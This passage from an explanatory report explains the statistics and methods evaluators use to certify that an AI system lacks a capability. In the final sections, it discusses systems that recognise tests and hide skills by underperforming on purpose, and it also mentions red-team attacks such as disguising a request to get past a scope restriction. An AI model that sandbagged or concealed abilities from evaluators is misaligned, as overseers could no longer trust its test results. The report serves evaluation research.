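| Cost of extension | People write each new rule: 63 for a rough prototype, over ten years' work for part of internal medicine | From a changed marker in a prompt to a large new training run, depending on what the model has already learned |

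## Which tests look for competence outside the declared scope?

Evaluators cannot read a learned model's limits from its weights, so they have to test for capabilities outside its declared scope. Researchers designed most of the available tests to find out what a system can do, rather than to show that it lacks a capability. A low score means something different on each test.

### Requests outside the scope

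The simplest test is to use the product as a customer would and ask for things it isn't meant to do. With the shop assistant, a tester might request a sorting program, a Spanish translation and a summary of a news article. She could make each request plainly, then disguise it as shop business, then lead up to it over several messages. Carro and colleagues distinguish tests with a single exchange from tests with several, and note that in red teaming, where testers attack a system to make it misbehave, people often find effective inputs by trial and error. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed the approach used by the customer with the two laptops. A tester who adapts each message to the last reply is more likely to find it.

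The tester should record whether the assistant declined, tried and failed, or succeeded. A program that doesn't run is some evidence that the model cannot write working code, but a polite refusal shows only that the instruction to stay within scope worked that time. A refusal can even reveal a skill. If a customer asks for a poem in French and the assistant replies in French that it only deals with orders, it has shown that it can understand and write French.

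Jo and Wilson argue that a test score is never a direct measurement of capability. It is evidence for an inference, and the inference depends on a theory of how capability produces answers. One theory they describe, the cognitive diagnostic model, gives each question two probabilities. The slip probability s is the chance that a system with the necessary skill fails anyway, and the guess probability g is the chance that a system without it succeeds. Suppose the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the assistant can and cannot write the sorting program. After one failure, the probability that it can is:

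P(skill | failure) = s / (s + 1 − g)

Hardly anyone writes a working program by luck, so g is close to 0. If an assistant with the skill would fail only one time in ten, s is 0.1, and a failure lowers the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 9%. But if the standing instruction makes it decline 95% of such requests, s is at least 0.95, and the probability drops only to about 49%. The tester sees a failure in both cases, so she has to estimate s from other evidence to know how much to lower the probability.

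An evaluator would test the transcriber with recordings that might prompt it to do something else, such as a spoken order to translate the next sentence, a sum read aloud, or a minute of coughing. If it only ever outputs transcripts, that supports the input claim for the kinds of recording tried, but it provides little evidence for the modification claim. Ma and colleagues, for example, had to read Whisper's internal probabilities to find its ability to recognise sounds.

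### Broad exams, and systems that cannot take them

A tester can also give the system a broad exam of many benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a fixed marking method. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, on subjects ranging from chemistry to law school admission. The result of such an exam is usually a percentage of correct answers for each benchmark.

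These percentages are hard to interpret because few benchmarks test only what their names suggest. In the version of the study published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) checked whether each benchmark covered a good range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to test while demanding little of other abilities. None did well on both counts. One benchmark of medical calculation, for example, depended mainly on finding the relevant details in a long text.

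The same study shows how this can mislead a tester trying to show that a model lacks an ability. A mid-sized reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly tested mathematical reasoning. The 59.1% came from GPQA, a set of science questions that required less reasoning but more scientific knowledge than the benchmark with the 61.8% score. A tester who saw only the GPQA result might have mistaken gaps in the model's knowledge for weak reasoning.

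Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnostic model has two versions that make this problem explicit. In one, a question needs every skill on a list, as their example 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so a failure shows at most that some skill on the list is missing. In the other, any one of the skills is enough, so a failure is evidence that all of them are missing. A tester who wants to show that a particular skill is absent should therefore prefer questions that need that skill and almost nothing else.

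Low scores can also have causes unrelated to the skill being tested. Two older models in Zhou and colleagues' study, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it, perhaps because their developers had not trained them to follow instructions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that could otherwise complete a task but gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors.

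One proposal is to supplement benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings, where people may help the system past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. Failure despite such help would be better evidence of inability than a low benchmark score. However, the trial cost about $1,000 and covered only one task, so an evaluator could not check hundreds of skills this way.

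A more basic difficulty is that some systems cannot take a written exam. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an external study that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission's research service, recommends matching each test to the kinds of input and output the model was built for. A common-sense question could be written for a chatbot and spoken for a voice assistant. But if a tester reads "What is seven times eight?" to the transcriber, a perfect transcriber will output the question, and the examiner will mark it wrong whether or not its weights hold anything useful for arithmetic. There is also no natural way to put a question about French history to a chess network, whose input is a board position.

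Burden and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of output are too limited for a model to show competence in any domain. In their extreme example, a model that outputs a single bit could perhaps show logical reasoning only by answering multiple-choice questions. They suggest ruling out, before any exam, systems that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. Those instructions may be spoken or consist of a few examples.

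This is a reasonable shortcut for the input claim, because a user who cannot tell a system what to do will not get much extra work out of it. It supports the modification claim much less, since an engineer can retrain a network to produce a different kind of output. Even for the input claim, the transcriber may be hard to rule out if it has markers like Whisper's, which give users a limited way to instruct it.

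### Ability profiles

The percentage of correct answers also depends on how many hard questions the testers included. Zhou and colleagues wanted an estimate of ability that would not change with the mix of questions, so they wrote rubrics for rating what each question demands. The rubrics define 18 scales, of which 11 cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and 5 cover areas of knowledge. The other 2 measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

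Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions. On a sample, its agreement with five people's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. To keep other demands from confusing the result, they counted a question at level 3 on one scale, for example, only if it rated no higher than 3 on all the others. They fitted a curve to the points and defined the model's ability on each scale as the level at which it would succeed half the time.

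Zhou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, which had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times each, the percentage correct would have fallen below 40%, but the model's ability would still have been 4.3.

The estimate also uses only the results of the model under test. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams for people use, usually estimates the difficulty of questions from the results of everyone who answered them. When applied to AI, it can therefore change a model's estimated ability if testers add newer models to the comparison, but a certificate should not depend on whether another company has released a product.

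A good profile should also predict how a model will do on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only the questions' ratings. They then paired questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had not, and measured how often the predictor gave the correctly answered one the higher chance of success. Guessing would score 50%. The predictors averaged 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Predictors based on the questions' wording did about as well or slightly worse on familiar kinds of question, and fell further behind on new benchmarks.

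The predictor is useful for deciding which outside skills to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests. It puts one pair in four in the wrong order, so it could easily miss an isolated skill. The new benchmarks were all sets of written questions for language models. Zhou and colleagues left out hearing and other abilities that a text-only model can't use, so the transcriber would need new scales and new questions.

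A low ability score does not mean that the skill is absent, because a model with an ability of 1 can still do half the tasks at level 1. The battery also contained few very easy questions, which made the weakest models harder to assess. In natural science, no questions remained at levels 0 and 1 after the researchers removed those with higher demands of other kinds. To show that a skill is absent, a tester would want many easy questions, because a weak skill would first show on those.

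Burden and colleagues, who all worked on the scales, propose using them to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. They would average a model's scores for attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and reasoning, and compare the result with a threshold. In their trial, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. They tried thresholds between 3 and 4.5 and thought about 4 best matched people's intuitions, but did not prescribe a figure.

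GPT-3.5 Turbo would fall below every threshold in that range, although it could translate, summarise and write short programs. Its low average reflects how well it did the tasks more than how many kinds of task it could attempt, so an evaluator could not use such a threshold to certify that the model was narrow. A threshold like this might still suit a law aimed at the most capable models.

### Weak systems that are general

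Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure strength and breadth separately. They assign each task a difficulty h and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Plotting ψ(h) against h gives a curve, and the area under it is the system's capability:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

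Breadth depends on where the successes lie. A system is fully general, in their sense, if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. To measure how far a system departs from this pattern, they first calculate a quantity M, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks:

M = ∫₀^∞ h ψ(h) dh

They then define the spread S and the generality Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

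Γ = 1 / S

Suppose a tester has 100 tasks, distributed evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. System A solves all 50 tasks below difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5, and M is 5²/2, or 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. System B also solves 50 tasks, but they are half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as A's. M is 0.5 × 10²/2, or 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

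| System | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every task below difficulty 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B: half the tasks at each level | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C: only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| D: every task below difficulty 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

A plain average cannot distinguish A, B and C. B fails half of even the easiest tasks. It could be a specialist that has mastered half the subjects and knows nothing of the rest, or a system that gets half its answers right at random. Both would produce the same curve, so the tester would have to check which tasks B solved.

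D matters most for a certificate. It does a little of everything, like the hypothetical assistant that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe, which can do only a wide range of simple things. But it fails 90 tasks out of 100, so a tester who saw only that score might call it narrow. If a buyer is worried about how many kinds of task customers could get a product to do, D is worse than a specialist with a much higher score. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite generality to a system that solves nothing, because that system's spread is also 0. An evaluator therefore has to report capability alongside generality.

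In a test where people and programs had to complete series of letters, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that two programs based on regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some difficult series that followed this pattern and missed simple ones that didn't.

If a tester suspects that a system is narrow, she can't assume that it will fail hard tasks just because it fails an easy one, so she can't skip the hard ones. The assumption would be safe for a fully general system, which by this measure solves every task easier than one it can solve. But a program like the two in the letter test may fail an easy series and then solve a hard one.

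The results also depend on how the tester measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, and found that which programs ranked as most general depended on which of two reasonable difficulty measures they used. The choice of tasks matters even more, since a program could be perfectly general on letter-series tasks and unable to do anything else. To support a certificate, the tasks would have to cover the skills that worry the buyer or regulator, so a tester using this measure of generality still has to decide what to test.

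### Tests of learning new tasks

Tests for competence outside the declared scope measure skills that a system already has. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish them from tests of potential, which measure the capacity to learn new skills and require controlled conditions for learning. For AI, the best-known test of potential is Chollet's ARC, now called ARC-AGI.

Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in closed shapes or completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet restricted the puzzles to basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. He also kept some puzzles secret to prevent developers from training on them.

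Kapoor and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that have recently needed successors as models reached the limits of older tests. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal.

A high score on puzzles that are new to a system is strong evidence that the system is not narrow, because it has learned rules that nobody trained it to follow. A low score is only weak evidence that a system is narrow. Early large language models could already translate and summarise, skills they had learned in training, but they did poorly on the original puzzles because they were bad at picking up an unfamiliar rule from three or four examples. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its tasks and manages its memory and attempts.

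The transcriber cannot take a grid as input, but a tester could adapt the design. Some speech recognisers, including Whisper, accept text from earlier in a recording as context. She could fill that context with a few lines that follow an invented convention, such as writing every number twice, and see whether the transcriber continues it. Success would mean that it had picked up a rule from examples, but a transcriber that failed might still have other skills that this test does not measure.

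### Transfer tests with an untrained twin

A transfer test measures how much a system's existing training helps it learn something new. The tester makes an untrained twin, which is a network with the same architecture but fresh random weights. She gives both networks the same further training on a new task and records how many examples each needs to reach a set standard. The ratio of the two numbers is the system's head start:

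head start = examples the twin needs / examples the system needs

Elsayed and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their trials with untrained networks. Those trials suggest that the tester should adjust the twin's training settings separately, because random weights can be badly scaled. Otherwise the system may seem to have a head start only because its twin trained badly.

Suppose a certificate for the transcriber allows an engineer 1,000 training examples, and the evaluator tries three new tasks. The figures are invented:

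| New task | Examples the transcriber needs | Examples the twin needs | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speaker's emotion | 400 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Finding engine faults from their sound | 30,000 | 33,000 | 1.1 |
| Telling speech from silence | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The modification claim fails for emotions. The twin's result shows that the transcriber had already learned most of what it needed, so the engineer's 400 examples only had to teach it how to give the answer. The claim holds for engine faults because the transcriber cannot reach the standard within the limit. It fails for telling speech from silence, although the transcriber has no head start, because even an untrained network can learn the task quickly. The certificate therefore depends on how many examples the transcriber itself needs, and the twin helps the evaluator judge whether the skill came from the model or from the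 new training.

A small head start is also limited evidence, because it applies to one task and one way of retraining. An engineer with a better method might use knowledge that the first method missed. A large head start does not prove general competence, because almost any training on sound would teach a network to pick out pitch and rhythm, which help with many audio tasks. A more demanding comparison, like the one Wang and colleagues made between video models, would add a second twin trained on a different audio task, such as telling bird calls apart.

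### Choosing tests for the three systems

For the medical program, the inspector's list of possible conclusions is better evidence for the input claim than any of these tests. A tester might still enter a few dozen odd cases to check that the running program matches the rules the inspector read. Broad exams and ARC puzzles are pointless because the program's menus cannot accept them. The history of MYCIN offers something close to a transfer test, with EMYCIN as a rough equivalent of the untrained twin. Starting from the full MYCIN would have given the builders of PUFF little or no head start over starting from EMYCIN.

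The transcriber needs two kinds of test. For the input claim, the tester should use recordings that could prompt it to do other work, including spoken instructions, other languages and sounds that are not speech. For the modification claim, she should run transfer tests on skills close to transcription, such as translating or recognising accents and emotions. The experiments on Whisper suggest that unlisted skills are most likely there, so a score of zero on a general knowledge exam would add almost no evidence.

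For the shop assistant, the tester should examine the product and the bare model separately. Adaptive requests through the chat window test whether the standing instruction holds. Exams, ability profiles and ARC puzzles should be run on the bare model, which has no instruction to decline that could lower its scores. If the shop uses a well-known model, its developer has probably published scores on many benchmarks. High scores in several unrelated subjects would be enough to refuse the model a certificate, and the tester could then spend her time testing whether customers can reach those skills through the shop's website.

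## How much does a clean result prove?

A test result is clean if the system never showed the capability the tester was looking for. Suppose the tester plays a transcription system 50 recordings in which a speaker asks it to translate a sentence, and it writes down every request without translating anything. A system that can't translate would produce this result, but so might one that translates once in a hundred requests. How well the test distinguishes them depends partly on the number of recordings, and the effect of that number is simple to calculate.

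### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system succeeds on one trial. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the system fails all n of them with probability:

(1 − p)^n

A transcriber that translates one time in a hundred has about a 60% chance of getting through the tester's 50 recordings without translating anything. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the transcriber doesn't translate that often.

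She needs enough trials to make a clean result surprising if p were 1%. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. Setting 0.99^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

If the system fails 299 trials in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success on each trial is below 1%. To say with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 failures in a row.

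When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the equation becomes roughly np = 3, and the upper limit on p after n clean trials is about 3/n. For the 50 recordings, that is 6%. James Hanley, a statistician, and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in an article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Doctors needed it because it is easy to read too much into a perfect record. A later paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, was aimed particularly at surgeons who claimed zero mortality from a series of operations.

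### A hundred statements at once

A certificate would usually cover more than one skill. Suppose an evaluator wants to make 100 statements about the transcriber, such as "it answers spoken arithmetic questions less than 1% of the time", and runs 299 trials for each. In the worst case, all 100 true rates are exactly 1%, and she would make about five false statements on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

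The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 100 statements, so each may have only a 0.05% chance of being wrong. Solving 0.99^n = 0.0005 gives 757 trials per statement, or 75,700 in total instead of 29,900. The chance of at least one false statement can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 5%, even if the tests are related. The number of trials per statement grows slowly, and a thousand statements would need only 986 each. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) concedes that other corrections detect more, but defends this one as the simplest that gives a valid range for every quantity measured.

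An evaluator does not need to correct for multiple tests if she issues a single certificate covering all 100 skills, and only when every test is clean. That certificate is false if the true rate for any skill is 1% or more. She could issue it wrongly only if that skill's test came out clean, which has a chance of at most 5%, and requiring the other 99 tests to be clean cannot raise that chance. If she instead certifies each skill separately, she publishes a statement for every test that passes, so each test is another chance to publish something false.

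The all-or-nothing rule is hard on suppliers. A system whose true rate is one in ten thousand on each of the 100 skills, a hundredth of the limit, has a 97% chance of passing any one test but only a 5% chance of passing them all. If the evaluator allows one success per skill, she needs 473 trials for each to keep 95% confidence, and the system's chance of getting the certificate rises to about 90%. The certificate could then claim only that the rate for each skill is below 1%, since some of the skills might have appeared during testing.

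### Stopping early, and stopping too early

Evaluators can sometimes save trials by checking results as they come in. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) describes using the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running comparison between two possible rates. This test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

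Suppose the evaluator compares a success rate of 1% with one of 0.1%. Each failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success is ten times as likely at the higher rate. She multiplies these factors as the trials go on, and stops when the product favours the lower rate by 20 to 1 or favours the higher rate strongly enough to refuse certification. Without any successes, she reaches 20 to 1 after 332 trials, and a single success adds about 254 trials. A fixed-length test that allows two successes needs 628 trials.

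A test that can stop early still needs at least 299 trials without a success to keep a system with a 1% success rate from passing more than 5% of the time. If the evaluator accepted 200 clean trials, such a system would pass 13% of the time. Stopping early saves trials only compared with longer tests that allow a few successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports claiming a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered. The evaluators had run too few trials to support the limit their policy claims implied.

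Kaur (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests for harmful outputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the security firm APIsec. The same arithmetic applies to these tests. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that produced harmful output on 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59.4%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence.

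### Belief before and after the test

"95% confidence" means that if p were at or above the limit, the method would wrongly conclude that it was below the limit at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that p is below the limit. To calculate that chance, the evaluator also has to say how likely she thought each value of p was before the test.

Prior expectations matter a good deal when no events have been observed, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established X-ray dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. But a doctor might reasonably have expected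 the new dye to resemble the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate was below 0.75%. Combining that expectation with the results from the 167 patients gives an average estimate of 0.022% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%.

An evaluator who claims to have no expectations still has to choose a starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues tried several that statisticians regard as neutral. The resulting upper limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8% for the 167 patients, and from almost zero to 23.8% with only ten patients.

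Prior expectations will also differ between skills. An evaluator who had read about Whisper would think a transcriber more likely to be able to recognise accents than to plan a chemical synthesis, so the same 299 clean trials would leave her more worried about accents. A supplier and a treaty inspector may also start from very different expectations. If the certificate reports the trials and the confidence limit, each can do their own calculation.

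The upper limit can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms, as a precaution, put the child's chance of having the rare disorder below 2%, whereas their best estimate of the rate put it at about 5%. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a program that marks answers automatically. If the program has never falsely reported a success in 13,000 answers, assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate would make her too ready to dismiss the first success it reports.

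### Better tests and bigger tests

Kaur separates the evidence in a test from the belief that a reader brings to it. The evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the worrying hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the reassuring one is. For n clean trials it is:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Here q₁ is the chance that one trial produces a success in the worrying case, and q₀ is the chance in the reassuring case. A reader multiplies her prior odds by Λ. If Λ is 1, her belief doesn't change, and smaller values are more reassuring. For a single trial, this is the same calculation as in the shop assistant example, with q₁ equal to 1 − s and q₀ equal to g, where s is the slip probability and g is the guess probability.

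In Kaur's main example, the 520 prompts have to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result gives Λ = 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean trials would give Λ = 0.073 and lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

A test can also have a better ratio if it separates the two cases more sharply. Kaur compares fixed lists of prompts with campaigns in which an expert adapts each message to the last reply. Her rates below are illustrative, not measured, and the last column shows the ratios converted into probabilities.

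| Procedure | q₁, worrying case | q₀, reassuring case | Clean trials | Λ | Probability of worrying case, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Less selective campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |

A clean result from one selective campaign provides as much evidence as clean results from about 4,400 prompts on the fixed list. The less selective campaign succeeds just as often in the worrying case, but it also succeeds 85% of the time in the reassuring case, so it needs five clean repetitions to provide roughly the same evidence. If both rates were 90%, clean results would provide no evidence, however many times the campaign was repeated. This is why Kaur objects to reports that give only the share of attacks that succeeded.

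A campaign could have a high q₀ if the testers supplied the skill themselves. In the image experiments, for example, a trained frame made one network with random weights recognise digits. A tester using such frames to look for digit recognition would sometimes report it in a network that had learned nothing.

To measure q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the capability. For the transcriber, an evaluator could fine-tune a copy to recognise coughs and music, then measure how often testers discover the added skill without being told about it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message is based on the last reply and so isn't an independent test.

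The ratio an evaluator needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur sets the target at:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

L is the harm from approving a bad system divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the system is bad. Λ is the probability of a clean result if the system is bad divided by the probability if it is acceptable. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks wrongful approval is 100 times worse than unnecessary delay needs Λ to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean trials if a bad system would show the capability in 1% of trials and an acceptable one would show it half as often. It takes 9,204 if the bad system's rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if the rate is 0.01%. If an acceptable system would never show the capability (q₀ = 0), about half as many trials are enough. A treaty inspector who thinks wrongful approval could contribute to human extinction would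 choose a much larger L and so need more clean trials.

### Trials that repeat one another

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, but testers often write prompts by varying a few templates. If the shop assistant declines "Write a poem about your returns policy", it will probably also decline "Write a short poem about your returns policy", so the second refusal adds little evidence.

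Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of variations, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The tester's 299 trials then provide about as much information as 88 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a model that represents the families directly, but both methods weaken the result.

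If a chess network always makes the same move in a given position, testing that position a thousand times provides no more evidence than testing it once. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so repeating a prompt measures how often the model succeeds on that prompt, but not how many other prompts would work.

Kaur found that a 2023 report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did not separate these two quantities. Its testers gave Claude 2 328 harmful prompts and sampled five answers to each. They reported that for four of the prompts, the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of troublesome prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. The share of troublesome answers can't be calculated, because the testers did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That share would be more useful for predicting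 what happens after release, because users receive answers.

### Nobody can sample "everything else"

The rate p always refers to some set of trials. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. A tester can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but the tasks in real work are not drawn from it.

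For the shop assistant, p can be tiny for the tester's prompts and large for someone else's. Suppose the assistant writes a program whenever a customer disguises the request as a question about laptops, and only then. If one in a thousand of the tester's prompts uses this disguise, 299 trials will come out clean 74% of the time. A customer who knows the trick can get a program every time. The tester could truthfully report that p was below 1% for her prompts, but her result would place no limit on p for that customer's prompts.

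Kaur tried to measure this gap between tests and use by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

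A list of tasks would at least define the population being sampled. The American catalogue that Uuk and colleagues considered has 19,500 task statements. If an evaluator drew 299 of them at random and one attempt was enough to show whether the system could do each task, a clean result would show with 95% confidence that the system could do fewer than 1% of the tasks on the list. The system could still do up to 194 tasks, possibly including the one that worried the buyer. Running 299 trials on every statement would take 5.8 million trials and would still cover only the tasks on that list.

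To extend a result to untested tasks, an evaluator has to assume something about how tasks relate to one another. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that a quantum computer's performance never improves as programs grow. The researchers test the machine on programs of various sizes, and if it passes at one size, they also credit it with every smaller size.

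The same assumption would support a claim that a capability is absent, because a system that failed a small task would also fail every larger one. But AI tasks have no agreed order of this kind. The assumption failed even within a single type of puzzle, when the letter-series programs solved some hard series and missed easy ones.

### A low rate is not an inability

Suppose an evaluator has shown that p is below 0.1% for the prompts an attacker would use. If the true rate is just under that limit, an attacker who uses a script to send 5,000 prompts will get at least one success about 99% of the time. The success is useful only if they can recognise it. They can run a program to see if it works, but they may not be able to tell which of 5,000 medical diagnoses is correct. Once they find a prompt that works reliably, they can publish it, and everyone else can start with a success rate close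 to 100%.

Kaur treats "rarely does it" and "cannot do it" as separate hypotheses. If a capability appears very rarely in testing, a clean result is almost as likely with the capability as without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A success that testers can reproduce is far stronger evidence that the system has the capability. If their procedure gives a false alarm only 1% of the time, one confirmed success multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by about 100.

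One response is to test for something easier than the capability that matters. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Cases* that developers must show a large margin of safety before relying on an inability argument, because later additions to a system may make it more capable. If the transcriber fails to add two single-digit numbers, the evaluator has better grounds for saying that it can't do accounts than if it had failed only at the accounts. This inference holds only if accounting depends on addition and the system isn't failing on purpose.

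### Systems that could hide a skill

Every calculation so far treats p as fixed for a given system and test. But a system that could recognise a test might succeed less often during testing than afterwards. In the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what an evaluator could establish about such a system from its behaviour alone.

Mahran describes the evaluator and the system by which inputs each can tell apart. Each observer's distinctions form a partition, which divides all possible inputs into groups that look the same to that observer. A system that can't tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, so it can't do any task that requires different answers to them. Being able to tell them apart doesn't guarantee that it can do the task.

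His worked example has twenty solutions to math problems. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so she can't tell a valid solution ending in 7 from a flawed one ending in 7. In each trial, she gives the system a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

Suppose one system reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with a valid solution that has the same answer. It passes all twenty trials. Another system reads only the answer and gives the same replies, so the judge can't tell which of the two also reads the reasoning. A third system mistakes an 8 for a 3, so it has to give the same reply to both digits. The judge can tell 3 from 8, so she will catch the mistake on one of them.

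Passing the test sets a lower limit on what a system can distinguish, but not an upper limit. The evaluator can expose a system's failure to distinguish two inputs by trying both. However, a system that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can hide that it also draws others.

A better judge helps only up to a point. If a second judge reads the reasoning, a system can now demonstrate its skill by matching the reasoning as well. But it can also hide the skill by continuing to reply with valid solutions. It will then fail on all the flawed ones, just like a system that can't read the reasoning, so the judges can't tell concealment from inability.

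Mahran proves this more generally. A system that draws all the distinctions a weaker one draws can in principle copy the weaker system's behaviour exactly. Even a perceptive evaluator asking varied questions then can't tell the two apart from their outputs. He concludes that behavioural tests can't show that a system lacks an ability unless the evaluator assumes that the system cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever the distinctions it can draw allow it to.

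The proof depends on several idealisations. A system's reply must depend only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier ones, and any randomness counts as part of the input. The evaluator is also guaranteed to catch a missing distinction only if she tries every input, which is impossible outside small examples. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a particular system could compute it or would try to. The system would need an accurate model of how the weaker one behaves. An imperfect imitation might reveal the pretence to a sufficiently perceptive evaluator, but she would also need to know how a system that really is weaker behaves.

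Two systems that always give identical replies cannot be told apart by those replies. This central point is close to common sense, and the proof is more useful for showing which remedies can work. Harder questions will not expose a perfect imitator, but looking inside the system or changing it might. Mahran also warns against treating a low score as a sign of concealment. In his example, a detector that did so would flag the system that confuses 3 with 8 and pass the one that was hiding something.

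### How far this matters for narrow systems

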